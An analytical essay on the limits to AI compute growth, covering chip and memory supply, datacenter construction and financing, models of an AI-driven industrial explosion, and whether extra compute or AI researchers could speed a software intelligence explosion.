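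Wei had a reason to blame his suppliers in front of his customers, but other evidence also suggests that wafers are a constraint. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, needs more wafers from TSMC, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*. Broadcom is also short of optical components and circuit boards, so extra wafers alone wouldn't solve its supply problem.

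Planned expansion of chip packaging looks slower than recent growth in demand. If TSMC takes until the end of 2028 to double its packaging capacity, that capacity will grow about 41% a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold has been growing 2.5-fold a year. Better chips will cover some of the difference. If the compute in each packaged wafer rose 40% a year, as compute per watt has at the record-setting sites, the total compute TSMC packages would double every year. Keeping up 2.5-fold growth would then require capacity from other packaging companies or a larger share of TSMC's lines for AI chips.

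Memory makers have unusual power over prices during a shortage. The investment bank Jefferies attributes this to supply constraints and the industry's consolidation into three companies, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). High-bandwidth memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

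### A year of extra lead time for each tenfold increase

Edelman and Ho argued that compute growth would slow because bigger projects take longer. A small AI lab can rent chips within days. A larger one has to buy them, then build a datacenter, and eventually pay for new chip factories.

| What the lab needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About 0 |
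| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new datacenter | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large datacenter or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major fab upgrade | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase adds roughly one year to lead time, since going from $30 million to $300 billion takes four tenfold increases and adds four to five years. In their closing caveats, they instead use eight months per tenfold increase and say that four months is plausible. They define lead time as the time from planning a new AI model to deploying it, which is longer than construction alone.

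Edelman and Ho also expect investors to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to check the returns from each step before paying for the next. They reason that a thousandfold increase in compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and that nobody knows what it would earn. They cite the disbelief that met Sam Altman's attempt in early 2024 to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure.

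They estimated that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute and was growing it 2.2-fold a year, which would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. With longer lead times, they put the date around 2035. Lead time alone would explain less than two years of that delay, because going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold increases. The rest requires delays to accumulate from one step to the next, as they would if investors waited for results each time.

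The effect of faster construction also depends on whether investors wait for one round's datacenters to open before funding the next. Suppose they do wait, and each round triples a lab's compute. With 22-month builds, compute grows about 1.8-fold a year. With 14-month builds, it grows about 2.6-fold a year, if chips and power are available. If investors instead commit to the next round before the last one's datacenters open, the shorter build brings each round's compute forward by eight months but doesn't change the growth rate.

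Edelman and Ho expected a slowdown, though they raised several doubts about their own argument. Better benchmarks might let investors judge returns before a model is deployed. Developers can start on permits before they have funding, a government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might speed up construction.

### Did growth slow down?

Sales of AI computing power grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since. Most of this slowdown happened before Edelman and Ho wrote, and it followed a surge after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees signs of further slowing since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia starts recording sales of its new Rubin chips.

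Growth at individual labs is a better test, because the argument was about a single lab's stock of compute. So far, the labs haven't slowed. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that compute spending was growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. That is triple its 2025 spending, an increase well above the 2.2-fold growth that Edelman and Ho started from.

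This doesn't refute them, for two reasons. First, little time has passed. By their rule, a lab that triples its compute adds only about half a year to its lead time, and much of the capacity that opened in 2026 was under contract before their article appeared.

The second reason is that labs can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15 to 20% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic has since agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's first Colossus site, which was already built and has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

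That room to grow is limited. If the two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the world total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five. After that, they can grow only about as fast as the chip industry, so the time it takes to expand a fab limits them too. There will therefore be no strong test of the argument until the late 2020s.

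The evidence on investors counts against Edelman and Ho more clearly. When Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure spending in November 2025, its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. By August 2026 lenders had committed nearly $50 billion to the project, and much of the financing was in place before Anthropic's revenue jumped, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). The lenders pay out the money for chips in about 16 stages, which are tied to equipment deliveries rather than to Anthropic's results.

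Investors may also be able to learn whether one datacenter paid off before the next is built. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, so lenders had evidence of demand within months.

### How many chips are waiting?

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of powered buildings to put chips in, not chips. If many companies are in that position, faster construction could add computing power without any increase in chip production.

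The number of AI chips sold worldwide but not yet running is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to operation, and about 12 million if they take two. That leaves 4 to 8 million, or 20 to 40% of the total sold, not yet running.

But much of that gap is ordinary delivery and installation time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said "within weeks". Chipmakers may also record a sale before the server reaches the cloud company. Faster construction would not shorten the time a chip takes to reach the server maker.

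Ed Zitron, who writes the critical newsletter Where's Your Ed At, has a much starker estimate for 2026, that more than $200 billion of AI chips are in warehouses (Zitron (2026), in *Where're All The AI Chips?*). At SemiAnalysis's figure of $30 million of chips per megawatt, those chips would fill about 6.7 GW of datacenters, a third of the capacity Epoch AI counts at the large AI sites. Zitron's total could be right without any chips being stranded, because normal delivery times could explain it. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. If about two-thirds went on servers, $200 billion is roughly four months of their purchases.

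The best evidence of stuck chips comes from Amazon. Business Insider obtained internal documents showing that Amazon's cloud business was storing Nvidia racks in intermediate warehouses, according to 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*. The datacenters had space for more racks but not enough power to run them. Amazon expected about $5 billion of these racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. The documents don't show how many were waiting at any one time. Amazon said that keeping hardware near a site until power is ready is good business practice.

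Faster construction would help Amazon where a site is short of electricians, but not where the utility is late in supplying power. AWS executive Prasad Kalyanaraman told staff that a shortage of plumbers and electricians in west Texas had led Amazon to pay for construction workers' housing.

Microsoft's spending also suggests delays in construction or power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion because outside companies were late in delivering capacity. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that Microsoft was at the same time rationing the chips it had, putting its own Copilot assistant ahead of cloud customers. Chips can therefore be scarce across the industry while some companies have chips they can't switch on.

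Clearing a backlog of chips raises running capacity only once. Suppose faster construction had cut the delay in getting chips running from two quarters to one at the end of 2025. Running capacity would have been 16 million H100-equivalents instead of 12 million, a third more. After that, capacity would grow only as fast as chip sales, one quarter ahead of the old schedule. Cutting the delay again would bring a smaller gain, and once chips go straight from the factory into a working datacenter, there is no backlog left to clear.

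### What an idle chip costs

Amazon used to pay for racks after installing them. The documents describe a new process, "Early Rack Receipt", in which Amazon takes ownership before the racks reach the datacenter, so it now bears the cost of any delay.

A month's delivery of chips worth $3 billion, written off over five years, loses $50 million in value each month whether or not the chips are running. Interest adds about $14 million a month at 5.75%, the rate on the largest part of Anthropic's chip financing. Waiting chips also lose value as newer ones come out. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who waits a year can get the same compute for about 23% less.

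The lost income is probably larger than either cost. In October 2026 an Nvidia B200 chip rented for $6.01 an hour on the open market, up 40% from January, or about $4,400 for a month of continuous use. If a megawatt holds about 600 chips, SemiAnalysis's $30 million per megawatt is $50,000 per chip, or about $830 a month when written off over five years. Large customers on long contracts probably pay less than the open-market price, but a month's rent at that price is more than five times the monthly write-off. Even old chips were renting well, so chips have lately held their value better than a five-year write-off implies. That could reverse if supply catches up.

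### Can the cloud companies keep paying?

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital spending. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large cloud companies was growing about 70% a year, while operating cash flow was growing 23%. On those trends, their combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter of 2026.

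王 (2026) compiled that quarter's results in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. For some companies, they were slightly worse than the trend. The spending plans in the table are from Fitzgerald.

| Company | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | When Epoch's trend put it at zero | Capital spending planned for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | −$33.5 billion | Mid-2026 | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | −$9.1 billion | Early 2027 | $195–205 billion |
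| Meta | −$2.1 billion | Third quarter of 2027 | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | +$18.6 billion | Third quarter of 2028 | $170 billion |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, was spending 121% of its operating cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). A $5.2 billion European fine accounts for part of the shortfall, but Alphabet would have been short of cash even without the fine. Its shares fell more than 12% after the results.

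Investors were still willing to provide money. By June 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had raised $255 billion in debt and equity, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). The ratings agency S&P expects six large builders to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover by 2029.

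Labs with little cash of their own can borrow against their future payments. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom guaranteed part of the repayment on $30 billion of that debt. The largest guaranteed portion, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest, while the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5%. The lower rate saves about $660 million a year on the $24 billion, but the guarantee accounts for only part of that, because those lenders are also first in line for repayment.

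Five other projects borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 GW of datacenters, which Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. Google promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders provided the money before construction began, so financing didn't delay these buildings.

Epoch AI's analysts conclude that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading labs. The Information, which hosted a panel on financing with executives from three smaller cloud companies, Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, describes capital, not compute, as the main bottleneck. Both can be right, because smaller cloud companies don't have Amazon's profits to borrow against. Guarantees also have a weakness, because if demand for AI collapsed, Broadcom would have to pay Anthropic's lenders just as its own chip sales were falling.

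Finance would become a tighter limit if growth continued. Epoch AI's researchers calculate that once the leading labs can no longer take compute from other users, fourfold annual growth would require capital spending on AI to more than double each year. Starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $4 trillion in 2029, between 3 and 4% of the world's economic output. Modular construction would barely reduce that spending, but if companies earned money from their chips sooner, lenders might be more willing to finance the next ones.

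## How fast could industry grow if AI and robots did the work?

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, calculates that an economy using American production methods could double its output about once a year if AI and robots did all the work. He expects several years of transition before growth gets that fast. His estimate depends on several guesses, especially about how much compute an AI worker needs. It matters for datacenters because some of their delays come from shortages of workers, such as electricians on site and boilermakers at gas plants.

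### How fast equipment can copy itself

A company that doubles its machines today gets little extra output unless it can also find people to run them. Robots would remove that limit because factories could make more of them. Growth would then depend on how quickly the economy's equipment could produce more equipment.

Suppose an economy makes a single product. To make $100 of the product a year, the economy needs $80 worth of equipment, uses up $50 of the product as materials and spends $6 replacing worn-out equipment. That leaves $44. If people consume $40 of this, $4 goes into new equipment and the economy grows 5% a year. If all $44 goes into new equipment, the economy grows at a continuous rate of 55% a year and doubles in about 15 months.

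Real economies have many products that go into one another. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts that sets out his method, Binder used input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. One entry, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. He combined the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how fast they wear out. He then looked for the fastest growth rate, g, at which everything balances:

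x = Ax + Dx + gKx

Here x is the yearly output of every industry, Ax is the materials they use up, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gKx is the new equipment that every industry needs to grow at rate g. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the mix of industries that grows fastest. In Binder's result, machinery makes up 17% of output instead of today's 1%, construction 20% instead of 5%, and metals 7% instead of less than 1%.

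Binder added costs and delays one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Assumption added at each step | Today's working hours | Round-the-clock staffing | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and compute cost money | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New buildings and equipment take time | 18 | 14 | 9 |
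| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

He thinks an automated economy would fall somewhere between the last two columns, so it would double every 9 to 14 months if it reinvested everything. If it reinvested half, he estimates it would double every 20 months.

Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 to make and does about $260,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. He also uses an estimate that matching a human brain takes a million billion calculations per second, which means one server with eight H100 chips could replace about 130 full-time workers. The robot cost and the brain estimate are both guesses. Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and plausible estimates for the brain span a factor of 10,000.

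In Binder's article, making robots and chips ten times as expensive raises the doubling time from 11 months to 18, assuming round-the-clock staffing. This doesn't support his claim that the higher cost wouldn't slow growth significantly.

### The cost of waiting for buildings

Materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing, and the faster the economy grows, the more output it loses to the delay. Binder estimates that each dollar is tied up for about half the construction time on average, because crews install some of the materials near the end. If money is tied up for about five weeks in equipment and six months in buildings, the economy in his model doubles in about 13 months, or 17 months if the delay for buildings is two years.

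If every building took as long as a datacenter hall, going from SemiAnalysis's 22 months for conventional construction to 14 for a modular build would cut the average wait from 11 months to 7. Interpolating between Binder's values suggests that this would shorten the economy's doubling time by only about a month, from 14 to 13. The effect is small because buildings are only about half of this economy's investment, and other delays already reduce its output.

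The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* makes optimistic assumptions about delays. Binder gives each industry its own lag, but he assumes that AI removes all the time regulators take and that builders match the fastest times anyone has demonstrated. He also leaves out order queues for equipment such as turbines and transformers, because they reflect a backlog and not the time it takes to build the equipment. These assumptions are reasonable for an economy that has had years to expand its factories, but not for the first few years, when a datacenter developer would still face permits and queues.

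Other choices make the estimate too low. Factories without people don't need offices or payroll departments, and cheap robot labour would make some older methods worthwhile again. For example, a 1947 steel mill used more workers per ton than a modern one but less machinery. Binder estimates that changes like these would give a doubling time of four to eight months. However, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels and four-hour batteries at projected 2030 prices would lengthen the doubling time with round-the-clock staffing from 11 months to 18, before other delays.

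### Why the changeover takes years

Today's economy makes too few machine tools and too little metal to start growing at the maximum rate. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder modelled how 71 sectors could shift towards that rate without anyone's consumption falling below its current level. He measured progress by the output of utilities, because everything needs energy and utilities expand more slowly than the other sectors that matter for growth.

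Energy output couldn't double within the first two years, even if the economy reinvested everything it could. With a half-year construction lag and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. The second is quicker because the economy spends much of the first period building up machine-making industries. With a one-year lag and 30% of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

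A simpler model shows why more money doesn't help much. Investors put a share s of national output into an automated sector each year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes. The time until it produces as much as the rest of the economy, doubling total output, is

t = ln(1 + gk/s) / g

where g is the automated sector's growth rate and k is the value of equipment needed per dollar of yearly output. Because s is inside the logarithm, large changes in investment have modest effects. Binder estimates about five years if investors put in 13% of output and about twelve if they put in 0.1%.

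Scrapping existing buildings and machines for parts would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and much of the surplus is housing, which is of little use for building factories. The model assumes that automation is mature from the start and that investors redirect their money at once, so the real changeover could take longer. It could also be shorter if companies had already moved a lot of production towards robots and machinery before full automation arrived.

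### Robots that get cheaper as they multiply

Binder held technology fixed in these estimates. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, considers what happens if robots improve as factories make more of them. It is a rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, and it sketches three stages.

AI first directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could raise physical output about tenfold. They assume that workers become twice as productive, that better management triples output, and that twice as many people do manual work once AI has taken over office jobs. The tripling looks too high. Binder cites US data in which a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and he assumes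 AI could remove only about a third of the differences between plants.

Robots then take over physical work and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the initial doubling time in two ways:

- **Factory output.** American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings, which suggests a doubling time of about two years. Better management by AI might bring this down to a year or less.
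- **Robot wages.** A $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year pays for itself in five months. Having to build new factories raises the estimate to one or two years, and cheaper labour lowers it to about one.

The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix gives "a few years".

They think the number of very small machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Their evidence is an analogy with animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, but unlike the machines, these animals don't have to make steel or computer chips.

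Davidson and Hadshar use learning curves from other industries to estimate how growth would speed up. They expect the cost of making a robot to halve after the number of robots doubles one to five times, and they assume that halving the cost doubles the growth rate. The table converts this range into learning rates and gives the time for a thousandfold increase in robots if the first doubling takes a year and growth speeds up in steps.

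| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Learning rate | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 21% | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 13% | 7.5 years |
| Cost never falls | 0% | 10 years |

The only robot-specific estimate, from the investment firm ARK Invest, is that costs halve with each doubling of cumulative production, but Davidson and Hadshar note that ARK doesn't publish its raw data. This 50% learning rate would be higher than almost any in the published surveys, and about twice that of solar panels. It also implies that the number of robots would be doubling in less than a day by the end of the thousandfold increase. Davidson and Hadshar's figure for the whole economy, three doublings for each halving, is a more believable guess.

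Cheaper robots don't necessarily double the growth rate, because each new factory still takes time to build. In Binder's simplest model with a delay, the growth rate solves

g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate without delays and L is the wait before new equipment starts working. Suppose L is half a year and a starts at 0.8 a year. The economy doubles every 14 months. Halving the cost of equipment, which doubles a, brings this down to 8.5 months, and halving it again gives 5.5. Without the delay, the same changes would take it from about 10 months to 2.6. Construction time therefore matters more as equipment gets cheaper, and the acceleration fades unless builders get faster too.

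### Would chip factories hold everything up?

One reader of Binder's first post argued that advanced chips could be the main limit on growth. The reader said that doubling chip production every year with current technology might be difficult however much money was available, because the industry is complex and has long lead times. This limit might appear after the economy's fourth doubling instead of its first, the reader thought.

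djbinder, Binder's account on the forum, replied that chip production is too small a part of the economy's equipment to be the limit, even with pessimistic assumptions about its cost. An economy can make up for long lead times by building more chip factories at once. He also conceded that he hadn't investigated chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside a broader industry category. When he later added an extra delay for starting up chip factories and other complex plants, the growth rate barely changed.

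That test doesn't settle the dispute because it covers slow start-up at an average chip factory, while the reader's worry is about the most advanced factories, which depend on lithography machines that only ASML makes. You can't detect a shortage at one supplier from industry-wide averages, and the changeover model is even coarser, with only 71 sectors.

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory argues in *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* that growth would be slow. The engineer estimates that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, capacity for advanced chips would grow 17 to 18% a year instead of 14%. Humanoid robots wouldn't change this much, because the factories are already automated except for maintenance and repair. ASML would also struggle to expand quickly, because its suppliers need time to scale up. Once a factory has the machines,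 it usually spends one to two years learning to make chips with few defects, and a single batch of wafers can take months. AI could analyse the defects faster, but the factory would still need time to make the wafers.

The engineer says the size of the speedup is ultimately a guess, and the estimate covers only the next two or three years. Those years overlap with Binder's changeover period, when he also expects slow growth. At 18% a year, chip capacity would double in just over four years, about as long as Binder expects energy output to take. The two disagree much more about what happens next, because Binder expects the following doubling of energy output to take little more than two years.

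How much this matters depends on how much compute each AI worker needs. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. At Binder's central estimate, those chips could do the work of about 325 million full-time workers. If each AI worker needed 100 times as much compute, the same chips could replace only about 3 million workers, and chip supply would limit automation from the start. Binder accepts that a thousandfold higher cost could slow growth considerably, but he expects AI to become efficient enough that the slowdown wouldn't last.

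Chips could also have effects beyond their share of the economy. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build and run chip factories, the extra chips train better AI, and the AI designs better robots. A delay at the chip factories would slow the whole loop.

### Does everything have to be automated?

The economists Jones and Tonetti forecast a much slower acceleration. In their model, automation makes output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060 than it would otherwise have been. They attribute this to what they call weak links. When a product needs many tasks, the ones that people still do limit total output, however cheap the others become. They describe the paper as very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated.

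Binder argues that automation frees workers for the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in 20, everyone could move to that task and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. This works only if workers can learn the remaining task. Most office workers, for example, would need years of training to wire high-voltage equipment.

The two forecasts differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation will spread, while Binder assumes it is complete. Grilo (2026) makes the fair criticism in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

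### Which parts of a datacenter build need hands?

AI could speed up the paperwork and planning for datacenters well before robots can build them. The table applies this to SemiAnalysis's stages for a conventional 50 MW hall.

| Stage | Months | What AI could do without robots | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting | 12–13 | Draft designs and applications | Officials' reviews and public hearings |
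| Groundworks | 4–6 | Plan the work and deliveries | Grading, pouring concrete and letting it cure |
| Structure and shell | 2.5–4.5 | Schedule cranes and crews | Lifting and joining the frame, walls and roof |
| Fit-out | 7–11 | Design the wiring, spot clashes and advise workers | Installing cables, pipes and equipment |
| Commissioning | 3–8 | Write tests, read the results and trace faults | Running the equipment and fixing what fails |

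If AI cut permitting by a third and commissioning by half, a project that takes 34.5 months from the start of permitting would finish about six months sooner. Most of that saving would come from permitting, and that part would disappear if officials took as long to review applications as they do now. Faster planning also can't shorten the time concrete takes to reach full strength, which the Samsung engineer puts at around a month.

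Some of the software, such as Aran Industries' electrical design tools, is already in development. Robots are further from ready. When Binder described their dexterity in August 2026, his examples were folding laundry and assembling cardboard boxes, which are much easier than connecting switchgear that has to work for years.

Fitting out a fully modular 50 MW hall takes about 225,000 hours of field labour. If robots could do that work at an electrician's pace, about 100 of them working around the clock could finish in three months, as long as they didn't get in one another's way. They would cost $3 million at Binder's price, while the hall's chips would lose about $25 million in value for each month they sat idle. OpenAI's goal of a gigawatt a week would take about 27,000 robots on site instead of 110,000 people. Robots would be worth buying even at ten times the price, so the obstacle is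 getting them to do the work reliably.

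## Would a sudden increase in compute speed up AI progress?

A sudden increase in compute would speed up AI progress, but a shorter construction schedule would cause only one such increase. If capacity doubles every nine months, opening every datacenter eight months earlier would give the world about 1.85 times as much compute as it would otherwise have. Growth would then continue at the old rate.

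The effect of extra compute depends mainly on whether AI research is limited by computing power or by good ideas, and researchers disagree about which it is. The answer also affects how much extra compute could shorten takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

### Three uses of compute

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes between compute used to train models, test new ideas, and run finished models. Extra chips help each use at different times.

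| Use | What extra chips allow | How soon they help |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A larger model, or the same model sooner | Months, because the run takes that long and testing follows |
| Experiments | More tests of new ideas at once | Often days or weeks per test, but many gains have to wait for the next model |
| Running models (inference) | More copies of an AI researcher, or longer reasoning by each | Almost at once |

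Experiments take the largest share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Altman said that validating a large model before training now takes as much compute as training a model did 18 months earlier, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*.

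Running models as researchers is the use of compute that has grown fastest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been 1% or less at the beginning of the year.

### A single jump in capacity

Suppose builders switch from 22-month to 14-month construction, have all the chips and power they need, and keep increasing project starts at the same rate. For the first 14 months, capacity grows as before because every hall that opens started on the old schedule. Over the next eight months, halls from both schedules open, and capacity grows about 3.4-fold instead of 1.85-fold. Capacity then goes back to doubling every nine months.

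The size of the jump is

2^(8/9) ≈ 1.85

where 8 is the number of months saved and 9 is the doubling time in months. The table sets capacity at 100 just before the first fast-built halls open. The last column shows a different change, in which construction takes as long as before but builders complete enough extra halls to double capacity every six months.

| Months since the switch | Old schedule | Eight months faster | Old lead time, doubling every six months |
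|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 22 | 185 | 343 | 252 |
| 31 | 370 | 686 | 713 |
| 40 | 741 | 1,372 | 2,016 |

Faster construction gives a constant 1.85-fold lead in computing power over slower construction. Higher throughput adds less at first, but it catches up with faster construction after about 16 months and then keeps pulling further ahead. It also requires chip and power supplies to grow fourfold a year instead of 2.5-fold. If chip supply keeps growing at the same rate, faster construction can only clear the backlog of chips waiting for a building.

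Cunningham and colleagues estimate that multiplying training compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. At that rate, 1.85 times the compute would add roughly four points. That is about a quarter of the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. The gain may be smaller, because models trained on more compute also tend to be newer and have better algorithms, which may account for some of the 6.5 points.

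### Where construction fits in the feedback loops

AI progress could accelerate by itself if better AI helped researchers make still better AI. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, of Forethought, distinguish three such loops:

- **Software.** AI finds better algorithms, which make the next AI more capable on the same chips.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips.
- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chip factories and run them.

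They call runaway progress a software intelligence explosion if the first loop, software, is enough to produce it, an AI-technology explosion if it takes the first two loops, and a full-stack explosion if it takes all three. The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't have to wait for new hardware. In March 2025 Davidson estimated that it would most likely produce three years' worth of AI progress in one year, and possibly as much as ten years' worth, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

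Faster construction can affect the two hardware loops, because new chips can't help design their successors until they are installed in a powered building. It shortens those loops only if the building would otherwise be the last thing finished. Suppose a chipmaker begins a two-year factory upgrade on the day a datacenter company decides to build. If permitting takes 12.5 months and construction takes 22, the datacenter is ready in month 34.5, 10.5 months after the factory. Modular construction would bring that forward to month 26.5. But if the developer already has its permits, even a conventional datacenter is ready in month 22, before the factory upgrade is finished, so building faster saves no time.

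Cunningham and colleagues add an economic loop, in which better AI earns more money and the money buys more compute. Faster construction also speeds up this loop, because halls that open sooner bring in revenue sooner. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger economic loops to work more slowly than the software loop. Binder similarly expects the first doubling of an automated economy to take several years.

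### Does compute limit AI research?

Sceptics of a software explosion argue that AI research is an experimental science. Millions of AI researchers could think of new algorithms but would have to test them on a fixed stock of chips. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance needs more tests than the last.

Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem:

Y = [0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

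For AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, human or AI, all measured relative to today. ρ (rho) describes how well labour can replace compute. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so the pace can never exceed 0.5^(1/ρ) times K. If ρ is −0.4, for example, research could reach at most about 5.7 times today's pace without more compute.

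| ρ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Maximum pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No maximum |

Epoch AI used a study of American manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that a software explosion with that value would end early. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15.

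Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He thinks the factory figures say little about AI research, for several reasons:

- The factory studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold. A software explosion would raise it by many orders of magnitude.
- They measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one (the median answer).
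- More efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips.
- AI researchers only need one good route around the bottleneck, such as smaller experiments, better-designed ones or better use of data.

The point about efficiency may not hold if the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs grow as algorithms improve and the number of such experiments stays limited. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, so the world can run far fewer experiments of that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. This is his best argument, but the number of researchers also grew during those years, which may have hidden the effect of running fewer large experiments.

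His argument about the maximum pace is weaker. He rules out most of the economists' estimates because he finds a limit below 10 times today's pace implausible. That judgement comes from his own reasoning and from conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe the limit is low.

Davidson's best guess is a ρ between −0.2 and 0. He says values in this range make little difference until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the table already shows a threefold gap at 1,000-fold growth. He gave a 10 to 40% chance of a software explosion, in which effective training compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) grows at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

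Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily compute can substitute for labor in AI labs. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how compute per employee changed as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. If labs respond by buying much more compute, the two are good substitutes.

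The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, which is above 1 for good substitutes and below 1 for poor ones, depended on the measure of compute. It was 2.58 using raw compute and −0.10 using the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its largest models. The elasticity can't be negative, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

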